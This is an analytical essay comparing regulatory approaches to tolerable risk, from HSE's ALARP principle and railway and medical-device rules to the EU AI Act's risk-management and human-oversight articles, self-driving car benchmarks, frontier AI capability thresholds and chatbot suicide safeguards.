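HSE has no formula for the disproportion factor. At the Sizewell B inquiry it suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public, and ten for high risks to the public. Its inspectors still use these figures as rules of thumb. The factor rises with the risk, so a plant just below the upper limit has to spend more on the same improvement than a very safe one.

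The same reasoning applies to the hospital. Suppose a second radiologist would catch half of the errors that now get through, preventing one of the two lasting injuries a year. HSE valued a permanently incapacitating injury at about £207,000 in 2003. If the second reading cost £300,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the hospital would probably still have to pay for it, because the cost is less than one and a half times the benefit.

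HSE does not, however, let a company use a calculation to justify an intolerable risk, or to avoid established good practice unless an alternative is at least as effective. It also does not accept the argument that a company cannot afford a measure. Most decisions need no calculation, because an inspector can compare the company's precautions with good practice. A new technology may have no established good practice, in which case the company itself has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

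### The rules for railways and medical devices

French railways have traditionally used a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. Suppose a metro line with drivers has one passenger death per 500 million journeys. A driverless replacement could have more accidents at the doors, as long as it had few enough collisions to keep its overall death rate no higher. The rule gives regulators a measured baseline, but if the existing system is unsafe, its replacement is allowed to be just as unsafe. For the brain-scan tool, the natural baseline would be radiologists working without AI.

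German railways have used a rule based on natural mortality, called minimum endogenous mortality (MEM). It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, which is that of children between about 5 and 15. The railway standard EN 50126 puts this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year and allows a new technical system to add no more than a twentieth of it:

2/10,000 × 1/20 = 1/100,000 per year

This is ten times stricter than HSE's general limit for the public and equals its benchmark for new nuclear stations. The starting figure is out of date, though. HSE's statistics for 1999 give a yearly risk of death of 145 in a million for British boys aged 5 to 14 and 115 in a million for girls. A twentieth of those rates would be only 6 or 7 in a million.

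The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without making the balance of benefit and risk worse, but it sets no numerical limit. The remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. For example, an implanted defibrillator sometimes gives a shock that the patient does not need. The manufacturer could reduce these shocks by making the device less sensitive, but its duty to do so stops at the point where the device would begin to miss dangerous heart rhythms.

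Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, apply them to each hazard, and then judge the overall residual risk against the device's benefits. The 2012 European edition warned that reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) could conflict with EU law, because ALARP lets manufacturers consider cost, while the legal requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" does not. The EU AI Act also requires residual risk to be "acceptable" but doesn't set a numerical threshold.

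These rules can lead to different decisions about the same risk. In HSE's chemical plant example, a neighbour's yearly risk of dying in the explosion is at most 1 in 100,000. The German rule would therefore not require the £40,000 valve, and the French rule would require it only if an equivalent existing plant were safer. ALARP does require it. Under the rule for medical devices, the company could not cite cost to refuse even the £500,000 redesign if nothing else would remove the risk.

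### Objections to numerical targets

People often misread a risk target as permission to stop reducing risk. Once the estimated risk falls below the target, a manager can report that the plant "meets the criterion" and reject further improvements. Defenders of the British framework reply that this misuses it, because ALARP still applies below the target. But that safeguard works only if someone enforces ALARP, and regulators in two countries are now reconsidering how far to apply it.

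In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in July 2026 to drop the similar principle of keeping radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice* that dose limits set the maximum exposure, while ALARA kept exposure as far below it as was practical. Under the proposal, the limits would stay and a "graded approach" would replace ALARA. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, quoted the radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey, who thought ALARA was a fair idea but objected to its ambiguity. In practice, the principle had forced companies to adopt ever stricter measures.

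British critics make much the same complaint about ALARP. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the prime minister, found that nuclear regulators often made costly decisions out of proportion to the risk. It recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government accepted that the system had become overly cautious and promised an expert panel on how to interpret the framework. According to *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026), the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late by the end of September.

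The critics are partly right. ALARP does have a stopping point, and HSE tells its staff that the principle does not require every possible precaution or the highest standard any company has adopted. But without a fixed disproportion factor, a cautious company cannot be sure where that point is. Letting ministers define tolerable risk would fit Layfield's view that the matter is not for experts alone. It could also weaken the regulators' independence, a concern raised by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers in *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026).

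Another objection is that it can be unfair, because the people who bear a risk may not be the people who benefit from it. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers people who live nearby but also benefits people further away. Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, so it can favour a scheme that is bad for a few people and good for many. HSE addresses this with the upper limit, which protects each individual however much others would benefit. Below the limit the protection is weaker, and HSE leaves the distribution of risks and benefits to public debate and political institutions. The problem is smaller for a medical device, where the patient bears the risk and also benefits, than for software that an employer uses to screen job applicants in order to save money.

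The most technical objection is that the uncertainty in an estimate can be larger than the safety margin it is supposed to show. HSE first estimated the chance of an uncontrolled release from a nuclear plant at about 1 in a million a year. After allowing for factors it could not then quantify, it could say only that the chance was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. With the same tenfold uncertainty, a risk estimated at 1 in 30,000 could be 1 in 3,000, which is well above the limit for the public. Lewis adds that analysts can omit hazards or miscalculate, and advises using the numbers only to support engineering arguments.

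HSE guards against this in three ways. It expects good practice regardless of the estimate, it focuses more on the consequences of an accident when the likelihood is less certain, and it expects companies to test how far their conclusions depend on their assumptions. If the only remedy at the chemical plant cost £200,000, that would be only about twice the £93,000 ceiling, while the inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. HSE would not consider this a compelling reason to omit the measure unless the company had already used cautious figures.

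Consistently pessimistic estimates can alarm the public and make companies spend too much on small risks. Caution also helps least with rare but severe accidents, because their risks are generally the most uncertain, as HSE points out. Even for common errors, a modest uncertainty can change whether a risk is judged tolerable. The hospital's estimate of two lasting injuries a year assumes that the radiologist misses one AI error in ten. If the hospital tolerates up to three injuries a year, that estimate seems comfortably within the limit, but if the radiologist actually misses three errors in ten, there will be six injuries.

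## Who decides what risk from AI is tolerable, and by what test

The hospital in that example chose its own limit of three injuries a year. EU law leaves the judgement of what risk is tolerable mainly to the company that supplies the tool, and sets no numerical limit. Developers of the most capable models also write their own criteria. For self-driving cars, by contrast, legislators have set the benchmark of a careful human driver.

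### What Article 9 of the AI Act requires

High-risk systems must meet requirements such as those on training data, documentation and human oversight. Schuett points out that the drafters of the Act did not expect these requirements to remove all risk. As a backstop, Article 9 requires the provider to look for the remaining risks and reduce them to an acceptable level.

The final text, given on the European Commission's *Article 9* page as it stood in July 2026, requires measures such that the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase does not specify who judges, but the provider does so first because it has to run the risk management system. A supplier of recruitment software also certifies its own compliance, whereas an independent body checks most medical AI. A national authority or a court may later disagree with the provider.

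The provider has to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" before it turns to other controls and to information for deployers. This requirement specifies what the provider must try, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. The provider also has to test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand. The supplier of the brain-scan tool can therefore choose the miss rate that counts as a pass, but it has to do so before it sees the test results.

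Article 9 covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. Read literally, it excludes grave risks that no provider could reasonably reduce, even though these are the risks whose acceptability matters most. A court might instead apply this limit only to the provider's measures, and not to the final judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The final Act omits a sentence from the 2021 draft that required the provider to communicate the residual risks to the user. It still requires instructions that cover accuracy and known risks, but a hospital that wants an estimate of the harm remaining after its radiologist's review may have to make its own.

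### How far the law adopted reasonableness

The 2021 draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that this was unworkable because a provider can always add one more precaution.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino drew their evidence from medical devices. After the Commission insisted that manufacturers ignore cost when deciding how far to reduce risk, the bodies that certify devices reported being unsure where manufacturers should stop. One piece of trade advice was to put any economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider this worse for public trust than an open trade-off, because companies still weigh the costs but outsiders cannot examine how.

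In practice, medical device makers show that they have gone "as far as possible" by meeting the state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same for AI, and objected that this would leave the decision about what risk is tolerable to standards committees and to large companies whose practice others copy. They cited Google, which in early 2023 planned to "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept to avoid falling behind OpenAI. They acknowledged that Google's earlier level may have been too cautious, but competition with a rival doesn't show what risk the public should tolerate.

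They preferred a test of reasonableness, which courts already use in negligence cases. It weighs the likelihood and severity of a harm against the cost of a precaution and the precaution's effect on the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 km/h would make roads much safer but remove most of the point of driving. The test can also be stricter than "as far as possible", because a provider may have done everything feasible and still have a system that is too dangerous for the little good it does.

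Fraser and Bello y Villarino take seriously the objection that this asks engineers to make value judgements that even judges find hard, and that a commercial provider gains by deciding that a precaution costs too much. They would answer it by weighting the test towards safety, for instance with ALARP, and by involving regulators and affected people in the judgement. The European Parliament had proposed some of this, and the Council, which represents the member states, a narrower version.

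| Proposal during the negotiations | Final Article 9 |
|---|---|
| Identify only "reasonably foreseeable" risks | Adopted, along with known risks |
| Cover only risks that design or information can reasonably reduce | Adopted |
| Reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design | Adopted |
| Require that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable | Adopted without "reasonably" |
| Involve experts and external stakeholders when relevant | Left out |
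| Weigh measures against the system's benefits and goals | Left out |

The legislators thus accepted most of the limits on the provider's work, but not the explicit weighing of benefits or the role for outsiders. This leaves it unclear whether a provider may take cost into account. Suppose a provider of recruitment software could remove a slight disadvantage to older applicants by retraining its model for €2 million. A literal reading requires the retraining because it is technically feasible, but a reading that allows for cost might not.

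Lawyers disagree about which reading is right. Some think dropping "as far as possible" allowed cost-benefit analysis, while *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* lists the lack of a risk-benefit analysis among the Act's faults. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "as far as technically feasible" would work only with other wording about reasonableness, and the final text contains only some of that wording.

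### The new dates, machinery and the European standard

No provider has to meet this test yet. Article 9 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because the standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 9 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

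Some systems will stay exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until the provider significantly changes its design. A recruitment product launched in November 2027 could stay on sale without any judgement under Article 9. The exemption matters less for software that changes often, but it gives providers a reason to delay improvements.

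The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises businesses that they have more time but not materially less work. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the amendment for leaving that work largely in place. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

The amendment's most substantial change was to remove machinery from the direct reach of the high-risk rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, present the trade unions' objection. They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails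 to recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes. They fear the new rules will be weaker than the old ones, and point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not require.

Their concern about the content of the rules is reasonable, because nobody has seen the final version. The delay is less unusual than they suggest, since the high-risk rules also don't apply to AI in other regulated products until August 2028. Machinery will therefore be covered later than those products only if the Commission misses its deadline.

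The draft European standard *AI Risk Management*, dated May 2026, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Management adopts a policy, and the provider derives criteria from it for each residual risk and for the overall risk, then compares its risk estimates with those criteria. Two suppliers of brain-scan tools could both follow this process faithfully and arrive at different acceptable miss rates.

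The standard was still a draft in the autumn. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, collected comments until 9 July, and the German enquiry on *AI Risk Management* closed on 11 November. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, decided to skip the usual final vote on AI standards if the enquiry goes well. In that case, comments will go into the next edition, so even a persuasive objection to letting providers choose their own criteria may not change the first one.

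### Can a provider accept a violation of rights?

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses. Suppose 10,000 equally qualified people, half of them women, apply for jobs through such software. It passes 20% of the men and 18% of the women, so 100 women miss an interview they would have had as men. Suppose also that human recruiters would have passed only 16% of the women, so that 200 would have missed an interview.

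Someone who judges risk by accident rates would call this progress, since the software has halved the harm. Many lawyers would object that each applicant has an individual right to equal treatment. Neither the employer's savings nor another woman's interview compensates a woman whom the software rejected because of her sex.

Defenders of risk management can reply that the law already permits limits on most rights. Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. EU legislators reasoned this way in July 2026 when they banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. They acknowledged that the ban restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but justified it as protecting victims and limited it to realistic depictions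 of identifiable people.

Proportionality is a different test from cost-benefit analysis. For example, EU equality law almost never allows an employer to treat women worse because of their sex. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club. Under EU law, Amazon could not have justified using the tool by how much of recruiters' time it saved.

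The law is more flexible about a neutral criterion that happens to disadvantage women, such as a lower score for career breaks. An employer may use one if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Suppose the supplier could drop the career-break score, still find equally good employees, and raise the women's pass rate to 19.8%. The score would then be unnecessary, and the software would fail the test even though women fare better with it than with human recruiters.

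A fixed numerical limit could miss this. US federal guidelines of 1978 generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact when it was below four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. The software's ratio is 18 to 20, or nine-tenths, so it would pass that rule of thumb even though 100 women would still lose interviews.

The objection is therefore right that a provider may not leave in place discrimination that it has found and could remove, whatever it offers in return. But some residual risk remains, because even after removing every source of discrimination it knows of, the provider cannot guarantee that none is left. It has to decide how thoroughly to look, and numbers help with that decision even where they cannot settle what is permissible. For example, a disparity of one percentage point is hard to detect among 200 applicants but easy to detect among 100,000.

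It is less clear that a software supplier should apply proportionality, a test normally applied by judges. The draft standard's annex on acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights is only informative, so a supplier may ignore it. *The European Union's AI Act* criticises the legislators for delegating critical regulatory tasks largely to providers without adequate oversight. The Act does require some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, but ordinary private employers are not among them.

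### As safe as a careful driver

Human performance is an attractive test because it replaces an abstract limit with a level of risk people already live with. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

A careful driver is a harder standard to meet than an average one, because the average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or far too fast. About 30% of US road deaths involve a drunk driver, but drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles, so without those crashes the death rate would be nearly a third lower. A self-driving car that was 20% safer than average could therefore still be more dangerous than a sober driver.

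The comparison must also be between similar journeys, since motorways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. By the company's figures, they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury.

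Deaths are too rare for the same confidence. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only one or two deaths over Waymo's distance. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human one. They used a slightly lower rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles:

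e^(−1.09 × miles / 100 million) = 0.05, so miles ≈ 275 million

The formula gives the distance over which a fleet no safer than human drivers would have only a 5% chance of having no deaths. The distance would be considerably longer if there were one death, or if the goal were to prove that the cars were safer by some margin.

Crash rates also don't capture everything careful drivers do. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A careful driver stops for a school bus whether or not a child is about to cross, but a fleet can break that rule many times without causing a crash.

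Even a good record might not satisfy the public. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving or human-driven cars. From the answers, they calculated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. Half of the respondents would find the risk broadly acceptable only if it were about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk. If Waymo's figures for serious injuries held for deaths as well, its cars would be about ten times as safe as human drivers, which is enough to be tolerable by this estimate but far short of a hundredfold reduction.

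Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) traced part of this demand to people's belief that they drive better than average. To them, a car slightly safer than the average driver seems less safe than driving themselves. That weakens the case for writing the public's figure into law, since most drivers cannot be much better than most others. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) argued that waiting for nearly perfect cars leads to more deaths, because human drivers keep killing people in the meantime. In most of the futures they modelled, introducing cars that were only 10% safer saved more lives than waiting.

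These are good reasons to allow moderately safer cars on the road, but they do not make it irrational to demand even safer ones. Pedestrians have not chosen to share the road with these cars. A software fault can also affect every car running that version at once, whereas human drivers make mistakes separately. A human benchmark is best treated as a minimum, with a duty to keep improving, as under ALARP.

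The benchmark works fairly well for the brain-scan tool if the hospital compares the combined performance of the tool and its radiologist with that of careful radiologists working alone. But it is a poor test for a general-purpose model that could help thousands of people attack computer networks at the same time, because no human professional does anything comparable.

### Why frontier developers set capability thresholds

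The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning risks on the scale of a whole society. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. Its safety chapter singles out four risks: loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

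Under the Code, the provider writes its own acceptance criteria for each risk and explains why they are suitable. These criteria are normally tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The provider then compares the model with the tiers, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The Commission's AI Office can question the result.

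According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires a provider to allocate responsibility within the company for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. This at least lets outsiders find out who accepted a risk, though the company still sets the criteria.

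At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". Most of the thresholds they have published since describe what a model can do, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The limits used by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), by contrast, are probabilities of death.

Developers prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds because they can test for capabilities. A company can give a model a set of laboratory problems and compare its answers with an expert's. The probability of an attack also depends on factors such as how many people want to carry one out, what other help they have, and whether the police catch them first. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes risk thresholds as more principled but harder to evaluate reliably.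 It advises companies to decide first how much risk is too much, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds in day-to-day decisions.

A capability threshold alone is a poor guide to residual risk. Suppose two equally capable models cross the same threshold, but one is available only through a service that monitors its users, while anyone can download the other. The downloadable model is more dangerous because its developer cannot block a suspicious user. The threshold shows when safeguards are needed, but not whether the risk is tolerable once they are in place.

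Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is even less like a probability of harm. Under the company's safety policy, the threshold is met when AI greatly speeds up AI progress, whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. In an amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

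Faster research creates risk indirectly, because new abilities may arrive before anyone has tested them or built safeguards against them. A company that waited for proof might have little time left to respond, so acting on an expectation is sensible. But an investor who read the filing would learn only that a warning level had been reached, not how likely a catastrophe was or how high a likelihood Anthropic would accept.

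### Numerical limits on catastrophic risk

Some researchers want developers to state their risk limits as probabilities. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could prohibit a model from raising the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose that a company first set a tolerable level of risk, preferably as a number, and then translate it into measurable warning signs for the model and minimum standards for its safeguards.

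The proposed or implied limits on the risk of human extinction are extremely low and far apart. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a failure rate of 10⁻¹², which is about 1 in 100 million a year if the rate is per hour, like the aircraft target. Extending HSE's line for chemical accidents to eight billion deaths would give 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE never meant the line for this purpose, and the two figures differ by a factor of several thousand, so existing practice offers little guidance.

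Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with such a limit. There are no past catastrophes to count, and there is no theory of advanced AI comparable to the physics astronomers use to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact. That leaves personal judgement, and a forecaster's good record on elections does not show skill at judging events that are very rare or have never happened.

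Existing forecasts partly support this. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but this did little to bring their estimates closer.

An eightfold disagreement does not always matter, however. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the two forecasts come to about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year. Both are thousands of times higher than 1 in 100 million, so both groups would conclude that the risk exceeds that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that the forecasts are still guesses, even if both exceed the limit, and that governments should not restrict a technology because of them.

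Their argument applies equally to a developer that calls the risk acceptable, since that is also a judgement about its size. The argument is weaker for smaller and more frequent harms. Banks record fraud and companies record network intrusions, so a regulator could set a limit on the losses a model contributes to and check recorded losses against it, though it would be difficult to attribute a particular loss to a particular model. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set such limits, because a company that profits from releasing a model should not also decide how much danger other people must accept.

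## What to fix by design before relying on a person

An organisation whose AI system exceeds the limit for tolerable risk has to reduce that risk by changing the system, adding an automatic safeguard or appointing somebody to watch it. The hierarchy of controls, safety engineers' standard order of preference for such measures, puts watching near the bottom.

### Why human action comes late

The version in CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance on workplace hazards from the US public health agency, has five levels, starting with the most effective:

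1. **Elimination** removes the hazard, for example by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical.
2. **Substitution** replaces the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based printing ink instead of solvent-based ink.
3. **Engineering controls** keep the hazard away from people with barriers, ventilation and the like.
4. **Administrative controls** change how people work, through training, rest breaks or limited access.
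5. **Personal protective equipment** includes gloves, hard hats and respirators.

The first three levels work "without significant human interaction", while the last two need constant effort from workers and supervisors. Removing a toxic solvent from a factory protects even a tired night worker, but a rule about wearing respirators protects only the workers who follow it.

Human oversight of AI is mostly an administrative control, so its effect depends on how alert the overseer is. Better design can reduce that alertness. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that reliable systems encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Suppose a radiologist's new tool makes 50 errors a year instead of 100, but the radiologist comes to trust it and misses 15% of them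 instead of 10%. About 7.5 errors a year now get through instead of 10. The radiologist's miss rate would have to double to 20% to cancel the improvement.

The order is a preference, and CDC accepts the lower levels while better controls are under development or when nothing else reduces the risk enough. Elimination and substitution are easiest while a product is still in design. A hospital cannot redesign a tool it has bought, so its best opportunity to use these controls is when it chooses which tool to buy.

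### A moving blade

British law applies this order to dangerous machinery. *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* require employers to enclose dangerous parts with fixed guards as far as practicable. Employers may use other guards and protection devices only where fixed guards are impracticable, and push sticks and similar aids only where those guards and devices are impracticable too. They must also provide any necessary information, training and supervision, but they cannot substitute training for a guard to save money.

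A workshop that uses a circular saw might first ask whether it could buy its timber already cut. If not, it encloses the blade. HSE's *General Work Equipment* acknowledges that some of the blade has to stay exposed to cut the wood, so the operator uses a push stick to keep their fingers away. A supervisor can correct bad habits, but could not warn the operator in time once their hand had started to slip.

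Guards can also depend on people. HSE's *Introduction to machinery safety* describes a worker who almost lost an arm to a cross-cut saw after only five minutes' training. The saw's guard was set incorrectly, and nobody had taught the worker how to adjust it. The regulations require guards that are hard to bypass, and HSE tells employers to find out why workers override inconvenient ones.

### A chatbot and a suicidal user

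A chatbot provider can control the hazard of replies that deepen a suicidal user's crisis or leave the user without help, though it cannot prevent some users from being suicidal.

A railway company could remove much of this hazard by limiting its chatbot to questions about trains and having it give a crisis number to anyone who mentions suicide. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot has fewer options, but it can withhold the product from a group for whom it is too dangerous. In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). If that judgement is right, OpenAI should consider whether to offer the product to teenagers in its present form before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

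The provider could use substitution, replacing the model's own words with a message written by clinicians whenever a conversation turns to suicide. This may create a new risk, because someone who has confided only in the chatbot may feel rejected by a standard message and stop talking.

Once a system detects that a user is in distress, ordinary software can display a crisis line every time, whatever the model writes. Research reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) suggests this would help, since chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. Detection still depends on machine learning, so some users will get no message.

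Human review comes after these measures. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets adults nominate a person OpenAI may alert. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT encourages the user to reach out to that person, and a small trained team reviews the case before OpenAI sends any alert. Reviewers may be able to tell a novelist's research from a real crisis and spare families false alarms. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, according to IT Brief New Zealand. An hour could be too long for someone in immediate danger, so the automatic encouragement to seek help must not wait for the reviewer.

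People can respond to a danger only if they know about it. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that a safeguard for teenagers had failed to alert parents, so even attentive parents had no alert to respond to. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (NPR, 2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

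A warning that the chatbot is not a therapist is the nearest equivalent to protective equipment. It is the weakest measure because it relies on a person in crisis to protect themselves.

### The same order in Article 9

Article 9 of the AI Act follows a similar sequence, with design first, then control measures, then information and training for deployers. A supplier of recruitment software might first remove a score that penalises career breaks, then add an automatic alarm that sounds when men's and women's pass rates diverge, and finally teach recruiters what the alarm means.

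The British rules for machinery are stricter than Article 9 in one respect, because they rank guards above aids that the operator has to use, whereas Article 9 does not rank automatic controls above human ones. If a risk remains after the design stage, a provider could propose a human reviewer even where an automatic block would work better. But the provider cannot simply assume that the reviewer will be an expert, because the text published by the European Commission requires it to consider what knowledge, experience and training to expect of the deployer.

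### What Article 14 requires of oversight

Article 14 covers human oversight and will apply from the same dates as Article 9. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements. "Minimise" allows some risk to remain. "In particular" makes the risks left over from other measures the overseer's main concern, but it does not permit a provider to use oversight to make up for skipped design work.

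Oversight must also be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. A tool that only changes the order in which radiologists read scans needs less of it than one that clears patients without a radiologist. The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these must enable overseers to do five things:

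| What overseers must be able to do | For a radiologist |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it often misses small bleeds |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that an unflagged scan may still show a bleed |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a 30% probability of haemorrhage means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Report a bleed that the tool scored as unlikely |
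| Intervene or stop the system safely | Switch it off and return to ordinary reading |

The Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, although a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest.

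The Act does not define how well oversight must work to count as effective. It sets no minimum share of errors that the radiologist must catch, and a provider can enable someone to override a tool without showing that the person does so in the right cases. Sterz and colleagues criticise the list as uneven, since a stop button is a concrete requirement while a proper understanding of the system's limits is vague. They also note that it omits the system's inputs. A radiologist may need to know, for instance, that a scan came from a machine unlike those that produced the training data.

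European standards may eventually fill some of these gaps. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but testing whether people press it in time takes an experiment, which costs far more.

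### Where human control ranks for AI

The workplace hierarchy depends on the assumption that engineers can build a guard they understand. That assumption is weaker for AI, where some of the protection comes from training the model to refuse dangerous requests. McDermid and colleagues at the University of York have proposed a five-rank hierarchy for AI that places human control third, though they consider that ranking debatable relative to controls inside the model.

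Whether a trained refusal should rank above human review depends on the use. Nobody can fully verify a trained refusal, and it may fail for the same reason as the model it is meant to restrain. A person is separate from the model and may notice something its developers never considered. But a trained refusal works within seconds in every conversation, whereas reviewers get tired and can read only a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's conversations. A radiologist who reads every scan may be a stronger safeguard than an AI tool's own confidence score, while a chatbot provider has to rely more on the model because no reviewer can approve each reply.

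### Does requiring oversight make matters worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that legal requirements for oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that people could do what these policies expected of them.

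People accept bad outputs and reject good ones. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges departed from risk-assessment software, they often did so to detain defendants it had recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations can increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, though both are popular remedies.

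Green also argues that oversight legitimises systems nobody should use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular. If the score cannot change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's concerns about error and bias still apply.

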